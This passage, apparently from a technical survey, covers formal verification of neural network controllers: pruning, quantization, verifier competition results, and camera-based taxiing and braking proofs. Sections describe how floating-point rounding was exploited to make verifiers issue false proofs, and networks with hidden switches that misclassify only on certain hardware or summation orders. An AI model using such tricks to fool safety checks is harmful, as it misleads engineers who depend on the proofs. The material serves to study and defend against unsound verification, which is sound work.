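Gokulanathan and colleagues (2020), in *Simplifying Neural Networks Using Formal Verification*, looked for neurons that were always off in simulations and deleted those that a verifier proved were off for every permitted input. This reduced the ACAS Xu networks by up to 10%. The smaller networks give exactly the same outputs as the originals on all permitted inputs, so every earlier proof about those outputs still holds.

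Pruning can also turn unstable neurons into stable ones. Suppose a neuron receives

z = 0.5 + 0.4x₁ + 0.05(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅),

with every input between −1 and 1. The lowest possible value of z is −0.1, so the neuron is unstable. Without the four small weights, the lowest value is 0.1 and the neuron is always on. The opposite can happen in deeper layers. If z = 0.2 + 0.3h₁ − 0.4h₂, with h₁ between 4 and 5 and h₂ between 0 and 2, the neuron is always on. Pruning the smaller weight, 0.3, leaves a sum between −0.6 and 0.2, so the neuron becomes unstable.

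Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, encouraged both effects during training. Making the weights sparse was enough to bring some previously intractable problems within reach. They then added a penalty for unstable neurons. If a neuron's sum lies between l and u, the product l·u is negative when the neuron is unstable and positive when it is safely on or off. Training therefore adds the term

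−tanh(1 + l·u)

for each neuron, which falls as the product rises. This made verification another 4 to 13 times faster, although the network had just as many neurons as before.

Engineers can also shrink a network only for the duration of the proof. Elboher and colleagues (2020), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. Suppose a and b lie between 0 and 1 and

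y = ReLU(2a + b) + ReLU(a + 3b).

Taking the larger weight for each input gives a single neuron, 2·ReLU(2a + 3b), which is never less than y. Its maximum is 10, so this proves y ≤ 12. For the property y ≤ 8, it gives a false alarm at a = b = 1, where it outputs 10 but the original output is 7. The verifier then splits the merged neuron back into separate neurons and repeats the check. Elboher and colleagues combined this method with Marabou and report that it made the verifier much faster.

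### Same size, very different effort

Two controllers in the 2026 comparison of closed-loop tools are the same size but were trained differently, so comparing them separates the effect of training from that of size. Sasaki and colleagues describe a simple robot that must pass an obstacle and be in a goal area after 6 seconds. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the second, the developers represented the uncertainty in each state as a set and adjusted the weights according to the whole set instead of a single point.

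| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved in 412 s | proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proved in 135 s | proved in 22 s |
| JuliaReach | not proved | proved in 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | proved in 33 s |

CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 640 pieces for the first controller and 25 for the second. CORA also had to split repeatedly for the first. The two controllers are the same size, so size cannot explain the difference between them, which is a factor of 180 for CORA but only six for CROWN-Reach. However, this is only one pair of networks on one task. Immrax analysed a slightly different loop, in which the command changes continuously.

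Kaulen's test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes, which Ladner and colleagues describe, varied width as well.

| Images and size of pixel change | Correct on unchanged images, narrow / wide | Timeouts, narrow / wide |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% / 85.4% | 6.6% / 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% / 57.7% | 1.3% / 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% / 41.9% | 2.4% / 4.0% |

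The narrower network had fewer timeouts in two of the three pairs and about the same number in the third. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained for larger pixel changes had the fewest timeouts, even though their proofs had to cover those larger changes. But their accuracy on unchanged images was 26 to 28 percentage points lower. If the same trade-off applies to controllers, a network that is easy to verify might drive worse in ordinary situations. The robot comparison doesn't show whether this happens, because it covers only whether each controller met the specification.

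The effort needed to verify a network can change even when its function stays the same, as happens when Relusplitter adds unstable neurons. Ladner and colleagues report that Relusplitter's developers applied it to ACAS Xu and several image networks, and gave verifiers three times the usual time for the altered versions. The altered networks are both larger and harder to verify, but the extra work comes from the new unstable neurons.

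### When rounding makes the proof harder

Rounding only the weights leaves a ReLU network piecewise linear, so ordinary verifiers can handle it. Small onboard computers usually also round the values passed between layers, which turns straight lines into steps. A solver that treats each step as a separate case must then consider 256 cases for each 8-bit value, compared with two for a ReLU, and the combinations soon become far too many to check.

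Alternatively, the verifier can enclose the staircase in a band around the straight line. For values between −1 and 1, the band is about ±0.004 wide with 8 bits and ±0.125 with 3 bits. The method is sound, but the errors build up from layer to layer, so it works worst for the most heavily compressed networks.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that exactly verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the property can refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Verifying ReLU networks with exact arithmetic is NP-complete, so a proposed counterexample is quick to check. Most researchers believe PSPACE-hard problems have no such quick check.

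The extra difficulty arises only when the number of bits is part of the problem's input and can be enormous, so the result does not mean that every 8-bit network is harder to verify than its original. At a fixed 8 bits, running the network once is enough to check a counterexample, so the problem remains in NP. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić also made the search for counterexamples up to 1,000 times faster than earlier exact methods.

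Rounding can also make a property fail at one precision and hold again at a lower one. Suppose a controller turns left if 0.40x is greater than 0.35x, where x is positive. With exact weights, it always turns left. Rounding the two weights to different numbers of bits gives these results.

| Bits | Rounded weights | Turns left? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.40625 and 0.34375 | yes |
| 5 | 0.375 and 0.375 | no (tie) |
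| 4 | 0.375 and 0.375 | no (tie) |
| 3 | 0.5 and 0.25 | yes |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | no (tie) |

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, found the same pattern in a network that reads handwritten digits. Its resistance to small image changes could appear or disappear as they removed bits. A network proven robust at 8 bits may therefore fail at 6 and be robust again at 4, so engineers have to verify it at the precision they intend to use.

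### Controllers that a verifier can list

Coarse rounding of the inputs can make verification easier again, as it did when Bak and Tran rounded the inputs of the ACAS Xu networks. Rounding divides the input space into grid cells, and the controller issues a single command in each cell. The verifier needs only that command, not bounds on neurons. The lookup-table controllers of Kresse and Lampert divide their inputs into such cells by design.

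Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO, which verifies such a controller and repairs it if the proof fails. It works as follows:

1. Start with boxes of possible states, each inside one cell. Apply the cell's command and compute a box that contains every state one control period later, and another that contains every state in between.
2. Cut the new boxes along the cell boundaries and repeat. If the set of possible states stops growing without touching an unsafe state, the controller is safe for all time.
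3. If a box leads to an unsafe state, try other commands for it. If none of them helps, go back one control period and look for a command there that allows two safe steps, then three, and so on.
4. Record regions from which no available command prevents a later violation, so that the search can treat them as unsafe from then on.
5. Different repairs may demand different commands in the same cell. Use a constraint solver to find one command per cell that satisfies all of them, staying close to the original controller. If there is no such choice, go back further in time.
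6. Change the commands and verify again from the earliest step that the change affects.

The car-following example shows why step 4 matters. At a closing speed of 40 m/s and a gap of 97 metres, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² will crash, but only after about 4.1 seconds. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, the search would have to look 41 steps ahead to find the crash. If every gap shorter than the braking distance is already marked as lost, the search needs only one step.

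The repair is a small additional circuit that recognises the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the command. All other cells keep their original commands, whereas retraining a network can change its behaviour anywhere. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO certifies is safe in the model, and that the procedure always stops. If the computed boxes are too large or the search tries too few commands, the procedure may return "unknown".

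### Three repaired controllers

In the first benchmark, a car follows a leader moving at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time. For gaps up to 30, in the benchmark's units, this took 163 seconds on average without recording lost regions, 29 seconds when it recorded them during the search, and 3 seconds when it was given the exact lost region at the start. For gaps up to 100, with the lost region given, it took 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour. Repeatedly retraining and verifying a ReLU network with the tool of Teuber and colleagues took 1,760 seconds and changed 48%. ReachECO's repairs also improved performance, raising the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

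The second benchmark is the spacecraft docking problem that no tool could settle in the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues. Kresse and colleagues used a larger starting region and followed the spacecraft until it docked, which took more than 850 control periods instead of 40. They certified three lookup-table controllers in 15 to 65 minutes each. One needed no repair, one needed changes to five cells, and one needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The controllers' rewards were close to that of the original neural network, which remains unverified. The physics was the same, so much of the difficulty in the earlier attempts probably came from bounding that network. But the two studies used different software for the plant, so the comparison does not isolate the controller's effect.

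In the third benchmark, a car steers past two obstacles. The original controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and then certified the controller. The simulated cars almost never entered some of these cells. The changes there may prevent rare collisions that the simulations missed, or they may only compensate for boxes that were larger than necessary.

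All three plants have at most four state variables, and the number of cells grows steeply with each additional input. With 63 thresholds per input, as in Kresse and Lampert's robot controllers, four inputs give 17 million cells, and the quadrotor's 12 inputs would give about 5 × 10²¹. ReachECO examines only the cells that the car or spacecraft might enter, but the set of possible states also tends to spread over more cells as variables are added. Its search requires a lot of computation when a mistake leads to a violation only many steps later. The formulas that enclose the motion are also specific to each benchmark, so engineers would have to derive and check new ones for a different machine.

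## Does a proof about the network hold for the computer that runs it?

Most verifiers treat the network's numbers as having unlimited digits. The computer in a car or aircraft stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. The verifier usually rounds too, and its code may contain mistakes.

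### Sums that depend on their order

Computers usually store fractions in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of leading binary digits and an exponent. A 32-bit number keeps 24 digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that only every second one. If a program adds 1 to 2²⁴, the computer rounds the result back down to 2²⁴. Therefore

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

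At 64 bits both sums give 1, but the same thing happens at 2⁵³. The effect is smaller with everyday numbers. At 64 bits, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Each neuron adds up many products, and the network's description does not specify the order in which to add them. A GPU splits a long sum among parallel units, and the split depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs the GPU processes at once. On some systems the order changes from run to run.

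A rounding error in the seventh digit of an acceleration command hardly matters by itself. But if the scores for a left and a right turn differ by less than the rounding error, one computer may advise left and another right in the same situation. A proof with a wide margin can absorb such errors, but complete verifiers also prove properties that hold with almost no margin, and rounding may break those.

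### Fooling a verifier with rounding errors

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such thin margins deliberately. Their target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes the network as a mixed-integer program. They trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs, and attacked them as follows:

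1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove that no permitted pixel change alters its classification.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted image that comes closest to being misclassified.
3. Change small patches of that image at random by up to 0.0000002 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and keep the changes that bring it closer to misclassification.

They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same network in PyTorch, a widely used software library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. In 18 of these, the image from step 2 was already misclassified. One implementation, which uses a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

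The attack starts from specially darkened images, so it doesn't show how often proofs about ordinary images fail. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations for unaltered test images as well.

CROWN was harder to exploit because its looser bounds cannot prove properties that hold so narrowly. It verified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard then designed a network to make CROWN produce a false proof. When ReLUs are always on, verifiers typically save time by merging the layers around them into one matrix, which produces different rounding errors from the separate layers on the device. CROWN verified this network as robust, but all five implementations misclassified some permitted inputs.

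Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger range of inputs than the claim covers does not guarantee that the proof holds for the computer, since a network can amplify a rounding error by any factor. They consider it more promising to restrict the numbers inside the network. If every product is a multiple of 0.01 and the total error of a sum stays below 0.005, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple of 0.01 gives the exact result. Integer networks avoid the problem because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as they fit into the available bits.

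### A network that recognises its computer

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave well on one computer and badly on another. They inserted a hidden switch into a digit classifier. The switch is a neuron that only adds up constants. In the hardest version to detect, it adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. In that order, the total is 512. If the computer starts with 2⁵³, it loses every 1 to rounding and gets 0, which makes the network misclassify its input.

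They ran the networks on eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size, and tested eight verifiers in ten configurations.

| What triggers the switch | Where the classifier failed | Verifier configurations misled |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bits (32 or 64) | at the chosen precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 combinations | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
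| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% where the switch was triggered. With the easiest of the order switches, the network misclassified almost every digit when PyTorch ran it on a GPU one image at a time, but almost none in batches of ten.

Some of the misled verifiers allow for rounding. They round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true real-number result lies between them. But they compute these bounds for only one order of addition. In (1 + 1) + 2⁵³, every step is exact, so the interval contains only 2⁵³ + 2. A device that computes (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gets 2⁵³, which is outside the interval.

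Szász and colleagues conclude that researchers should verify the program that runs on the device instead of the ideal network, but they don't offer a verifier that does this. They expect such a verifier to need strong assumptions, such as a fixed order of operations that it follows exactly. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, so covering every possible order may be impractical.

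Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a weight of 2⁵³ next to weights of 1, so these switches matter mainly to a company that buys a network from a supplier it does not trust. A company that trains its own controller is more likely to have trouble with proofs that hold only by a thin margin.

### Building the error into the proof

Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. The developers do not make this claim for GPUs, and PyRAT ran on a GPU machine in the 2026 competition. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT, but their proof that a verifier can miss the device's result also covers a zonotope method that accounts for rounding, and PyRAT relies on zonotopes.

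Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, treat the rounding error as a disturbance in the closed loop. They extend VerSAILLE, which turns a proof that the system is safe for all time into a property to check on the network. In one example, a robot at distance p from a wall chooses its velocity v towards the wall once a second. It may choose any v that doesn't take it past the wall within that second. If the robot can only move forwards, then at p = 0 the only safe choice is v = 0, and the slightest error causes a collision. Even if it brakes earlier, repeated small errors can still push it into the wall, so it must be able to reverse.

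Suppose it can, and its controller is

v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10).

At the wall, this gives v = −0.5, so the robot backs away. If the sensor reads 0.25 too far and the command is 0.25 too high, v is still about −0.006, so the robot is safe with errors of up to 0.25 in each. With 10 in place of 9.5, v would be 0 at the wall, which is safe only if the arithmetic is exact.

For a neural controller, the method has three steps:

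1. Check that the control envelope, the list of permitted commands, contains a command in every state that stays safe under any error up to a limit δ.
2. Verify that the network's command, plus any error up to δ, always lies within the envelope.
3. Use the program Daisy to choose how many bits to give each number so that the total rounding error is provably at most δ. Daisy produces fixed-point code, which stores numbers as scaled integers, and a compiler turns it into a circuit for an FPGA.

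A larger δ can make the program smaller and faster. For the robot, a version that uses 32 bits throughout has an error of at most 0.0000054 and takes 68 clock cycles. Since the proof holds for errors up to 0.25, Daisy could reduce the program to at most 17 bits and 30 cycles.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert applied the method to two cruise controllers with 256 ReLUs each and two VerticalCAS networks with 270 each. The VerticalCAS networks determine the next advisory when the current one is "do not climb" or "do not descend".

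| Controller | Verification, exact arithmetic | Verification with errors | Generating the program | Clock cycles per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 567 |
| Cruise control, three commands | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 579 |
| VerticalCAS, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 655 |
| VerticalCAS, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 656 |

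The original envelope for the first cruise controller failed step 1. It allowed the car to come so close that only full braking could prevent a crash, so any shortfall in braking would cause one. The team had to revise the envelope and prove it safe again before they could verify the network.

These programs use many bits per number. The first cruise controller's acceleration command is allowed an error of up to 1.0, yet Daisy needed 31 or 32 bits to guarantee this. The VerticalCAS networks needed about 40. Kresse and Lampert's robot controllers needed only 2 or 3 bits per weight, but that result comes from simulations, not a proof. Daisy has to cover the worst case, in which rounding errors never cancel, and it probably overestimates how far they can build up.

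The limit δ must also cover errors in carrying out the command, such as those caused by worn brakes. If rounding uses up all of δ, there is no margin left for these errors. The cruise-control proofs assume no sensor error, although the method could include it.

### When the verifier is wrong

The network check in step 2 relies on nnenum, a verifier with 58 entries in the 2026 competition's list of incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues list 94 for NeuralSAT and 1 for α,β-CROWN. Agate has the most, 955, but it is an early prototype, and its developer attributes some of its poor results to a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. The counts combine counterexample failures with false proofs, which are far more dangerous, so they don't show how often each tool declared an unsafe network safe. They also exclude any false proof that no other tool refuted.

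SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if none of the outputs it finds violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The scoring cannot distinguish a proof from a good guess, so the organisers credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and recorded only two incorrect results.

Even counterexamples are hard to judge when the output comes very close to the limit. In the two-neuron network from the comparison of verifiers, the output y never exceeds 2, so the property y ≤ 2 is true. But earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by a small tolerance. An input with y = 2 could therefore pass as a violation, and a tool that proved the property and a tool that reported a counterexample could both be counted as correct.

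In 2026 the organisers ran each submitted input through a fixed version of one program, ONNX Runtime. The input had to lie exactly within the permitted set. If the output also violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and refuted any tool's claim to have proved the property. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still got full points, but the counterexample could not be used against other tools. The tolerance was necessary because a tool and ONNX Runtime may round differently. ONNX Runtime's own results are rounded too, so borderline verdicts may still depend on the software, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge.

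### Planting the answer in advance

Testers need problems with known answers to catch false proofs. One of the competition's benchmarks translates 100 logic formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses networks trained to contain violations that are hard to find. It was created in response to a 2023 incident in which Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark of image transformers. No other tool could refute the proofs, but they later turned out to be unsound.

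For each planted violation, they chose a random input near the edge of the permitted set and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they trained it to classify correctly the inputs that a standard search for counterexamples had found in the last 300 rounds of training. They kept only the violations that stronger searches also missed, which left 206 in 26 networks. They mixed in ordinary problems so that developers could not simply assume that every property was false. (In the 2025 competition's version every instance had a counterexample, as Kaulen and colleagues note, so any reported proof pointed to a bug.)

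The benchmark exposed false proofs by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with nine planted violations, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "proved" all nine violated properties when they split on neurons. Both tools compute bounds with the same library, which mishandled layers that average over overlapping patches of an image. The library's developers fixed the bug, but verifiers that share code can share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence. Marabou's errors may come from its interaction with the optimiser Gurobi, but Zhou and colleagues could not establish the cause.

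No false proofs were found for fully connected ReLU networks, the type used in most verified controllers. This is only mildly reassuring, because the verifiers left most of the verification problems for these networks undecided.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Some verifiers, such as Marabou, write out their proofs as cases with multipliers for a separate program to check. The checker doesn't need to search, so it can be short enough for people to review, and it can calculate with exact fractions.

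Rounding errors in the search then do little harm. Suppose the property is y ≤ 2.5 and only the first neuron of the example network is on, so that y = x₁ + x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, each with a multiplier of 1, gives y ≤ 2. If rounding changes the first multiplier to 0.9999999, a term of 0.0000001·x₁ is left over. Since x₁ is at most 1, the checker can bound this term too, and the proof still holds. If a wrong multiplier leaves a large remainder, the checker rejects the proof.

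Zhou and colleagues note that each such method works only with the verifier it was built for. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Even a checked proof normally applies to the ideal network, so engineers still need a limit on the device's rounding error. If that limit is 0.1, proving y ≤ 2.4 for the ideal network ensures y ≤ 2.5 on the device.

Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, strengthens the case for checkable proofs. Its developers at Stony Brook University call it "vibe-coded", meaning an AI wrote the code from their instructions. They built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines most known methods, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, with its own branch-and-bound solver for GPUs.

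Vibecheck does not appear in the list of incorrect results, while nnenum, an older tool from the same group, has 58 entries. The organisers could check Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples by running the networks, but the only check on its 1,947 proofs was that no other tool produced a valid counterexample. The same was true of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 proofs, and that tool had the averaging bug despite years of work by specialists. An engineer who wants to rely on one of these proofs needs a way to check it, whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

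## Can a network that steers from camera images be verified?

Most of the controllers in the proofs so far receive a few physical quantities, such as a gap and a closing speed. A network like DAVE-2 receives only the brightness values of an image. This makes a proof harder because camera-based driving networks are much larger, and because nobody can write down the set of images that a safety property should cover.

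### Verified and deployed sizes

| System | Parameters | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Car-following controller | 1,800 | 5 numbers |
| ACAS Xu, each network | 13,000 | 5 numbers |
| Emergency braking from colour images | 127,000 | 32 × 32 pixels |
| Aircraft taxiing from grayscale images | 232,000 | 8 × 16 pixels |
| DAVE-2 (2016) | 250,000 | 66 × 200 pixels |
| Tesla's version 15 (2026) | about 10 billion | camera video |
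| NVIDIA's Alpamayo models (2026) | 10–34 billion | camera video |

The braking figure combines a perception network of 98,000 parameters with an image generator of 29,000. The taxiing figure counts only the generator, because the controller is tiny. Researchers have proved closed-loop properties of the first four systems, at least from some starting states. DAVE-2 is hardly larger than the taxiing system, so its parameter count alone would not rule out a proof. Tesla's current network is 40,000 times as large as DAVE-2.

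Verifiers have handled VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but only for small changes to single photographs. In a closed loop, verification reaches its limit at much smaller sizes. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that a braking problem with an image generator of 3.9 million parameters did not fit in the memory of an H100 chip.

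### No formula for a pedestrian

For a car-following controller, "the gap is below 20 metres" is an inequality on one input. The requirement "brake whenever the image shows a pedestrian" needs the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, and no formula defines that set. A trained pedestrian detector cannot define it either, because the proof would then inherit the detector's mistakes. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, met the same difficulty with a taxiing aircraft, where they would have had to define every combination of pixels that looks like a runway. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Katz of Reluplex.)

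Researchers therefore often prove robustness to pixel changes instead. They take a recorded image x₀, let every pixel change by up to ε, and prove that the command f changes by at most τ:

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ τ.

This property does not make driving safe. A network that always steers straight ahead is perfectly robust, but it would leave the road at a bend. If a network overlooks a pedestrian in x₀, the proof guarantees that it reacts just as little to every slightly altered version of the image. The proof also covers only images close to recorded ones. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) points out that raising ε until the set includes the same road at night doesn't help, because the set then also contains images that no camera can form. For a uniformly grey image with brightness 0.5, ε = 0.5 already includes every possible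 image.

Safe driving does not always require robustness either. A network may fail only on pixel patterns that no lens or weather produces, and even a real error may be too brief to matter. Ghalan and colleagues simulated a car driving at 20 miles per hour with 0.67 metres of room on each side. A steering error of 0.84 degrees uses up that room in 1.85 seconds, but in a single control period of 0.2 seconds it moves the car sideways by less than a centimetre. When they judged networks by their worst single image, they rejected some that kept the car in its lane.

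### Generating the runway from the aircraft's position

The main way around the specification problem is to train a second network that generates images, then prove the property for every image it can generate. Katz and colleagues did this for a Cessna 208B taxiing down a runway at 5 m/s in the flight simulator X-Plane. The state consists of the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. A small network called TaxiNet estimates both from the image of a camera on the right wing. A fixed rule then uses these estimates to set the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

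The camera images first had to be made smaller. According to Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, TaxiNet receives 8 by 16 pixel grayscale versions of colour images that are originally 200 by 360 pixels. This reduces each image from 216,000 numbers to 128.

The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which it trains against a second network, the discriminator, that tries to tell its images from real ones. Its four inputs are p, θ and two nuisance variables for other changes in the picture, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulated images, then distilled it into a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons because most verifiers could not handle the original.

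Feeding the generator's output into TaxiNet gives one joined network with four inputs instead of 128. It also preserves the relationships between pixels. Imagine a camera with two pixels whose brightness depends on the position p, in metres, and on the lighting z:

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.03p + z, x₂ = 0.5 − 0.03p + z, with z between −0.2 and 0.2.

Let the steering command be u = −10(x₁ − x₂). In the joined network, z cancels and u = −0.6p. For p between 1 and 2 metres, the command is between −1.2 and −0.6, which always steers back towards the centre. A verifier that uses only each pixel's range must allow any x₁ from 0.33 to 0.76 and any x₂ from 0.24 to 0.67. The command could then be anything from −5.2 to 3.4, which includes both left and right, so the verifier cannot determine which way the network steers.

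The proof goes as follows:

1. Divide the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use branch and bound on the joined network to find the smallest and largest steering angle for any state in the cell and any values of the nuisance variables.
3. Use the equations of motion to list every cell the aircraft may enter next.
4. Mark all cells off the runway as failures. Then keep marking cells from which the aircraft may enter a marked cell, until no new ones appear. The unmarked cells are safe.

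The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the initial heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards and probably has no time to turn. In a second analysis, the aircraft started anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. The set of possible states shrank to a small region around the centreline and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so the aircraft stays in that region from then on.

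These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. It was trained on images from a single 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. A generator can also fail to reproduce parts of its training data. One version produced only views from between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof using it would not have covered much of what the camera sees on an ordinary runway.

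To detect such omissions, they computed how far each training image is from the nearest image the generator can make. For the generator they chose, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is reassuring for the simulated runway, but a small difference between images doesn't guarantee a small difference in steering. They also cut the range of the nuisance variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. The distances hardly changed, but what the proof covers still depends on choices made by the generator's designers.

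### From taxiing to braking

Ladner and colleagues describe two benchmarks in the 2026 competition that use joined networks. The 60 instances of LinearizeNN test whether the taxiing network's output stays within a given margin of a linear formula. Where it does, a closed-loop tool can use the formula plus the margin in place of the network.

In the cGAN benchmark, a generator produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a discriminator estimates the distance from the image. In each of the 21 instances, the verifier must determine whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance over small ranges of that distance and of four noise inputs. The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some are vision transformers. A proof shows that two networks trained together are consistent with each other, but it is not evidence that the discriminator would estimate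 distance correctly from a real photograph.

Cai and colleagues also set up a closed-loop problem in which a simulated car must stop short of a stationary obstacle. The car sets its braking 20 times a second, based on its speed and a distance estimated from camera images. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Akinwande and colleagues later analysed the same problem.

| Image generator | Analysis | Safe cells | Unsafe cells | Undecided | GPU-hours |
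|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grayscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grayscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New generator, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A cell counts as unsafe if a single simulated run from it fails. Some failures may be unavoidable, since a fast car close to the obstacle cannot brake in time. Akinwande and colleagues proved 2,208 of the 3,867 additional safe cells by following the reachable states forwards. Another 1,105 needed a search from both ends, in which they computed the states reachable up to an intermediate step and showed that none can lead to a collision in the remaining time. In the colour version, they had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells.

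They also compared perception networks for the colour version, allowing 10 GPU-hours for each. They proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters, but only 10 with a network of 1.73 million parameters that uses attention, the main operation in transformers. The smaller network was less accurate, however, misjudging distances by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 metres for the larger one.

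Researchers disagree about how to handle the generator's noise inputs. In a GAN these inputs have no physical meaning, so a proof over a range of noise values does not correspond to any stated range of conditions. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes them, so that each state produces exactly one image. On a braking system and three standard control tasks, this method's bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN, but the proof covers no variation in light or weather. Akinwande and colleagues instead use physical quantities such as the lighting, each with a stated range. Their generator also reproduces unseen simulated images more faithfully than much larger GANs, but they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera.

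### Steering through fog

The taxiing and braking networks estimate a position or a distance, which a separate controller then uses. Ghalan and colleagues analysed networks that turn images directly into steering commands, as DAVE-2 does. They trained four such networks in the driving simulator CARLA, two for a highway and two for an urban arterial road. For each road, they trained one network only on clear conditions and the other also on fog, night and low sun. They distilled all four from DAVE-2-type teachers with about 107,000 ReLUs. The distilled networks have between 5,152 and 101,888, so the largest is close in size to the teachers.

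This method needs no trained generator. The simulator renders the view from one position twice, for example in clear weather and in fog, and the verifier considers every blend of the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

Each position then has only one unknown, the strength s. CROWN bounds how far the steering can move from its value in clear weather. Ghalan and colleagues average these deviations over the lap, reasoning that brief errors in opposite directions cancel, and compare the average with the tolerance of 0.84 degrees. On the arterial road, this took a few minutes of GPU time for 133 positions.

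Leaving out clear weather, the verification results matched the simulated drives in all six combinations of network and condition on the highway, and in four of six on the arterial road. In the other two, the network trained on all conditions kept its lane in fog and at night but failed the verification. The analysis lets the strength of the condition vary freely from one position to the next, and some of the resulting patterns, which don't occur in any simulated drive, push the average beyond the tolerance.

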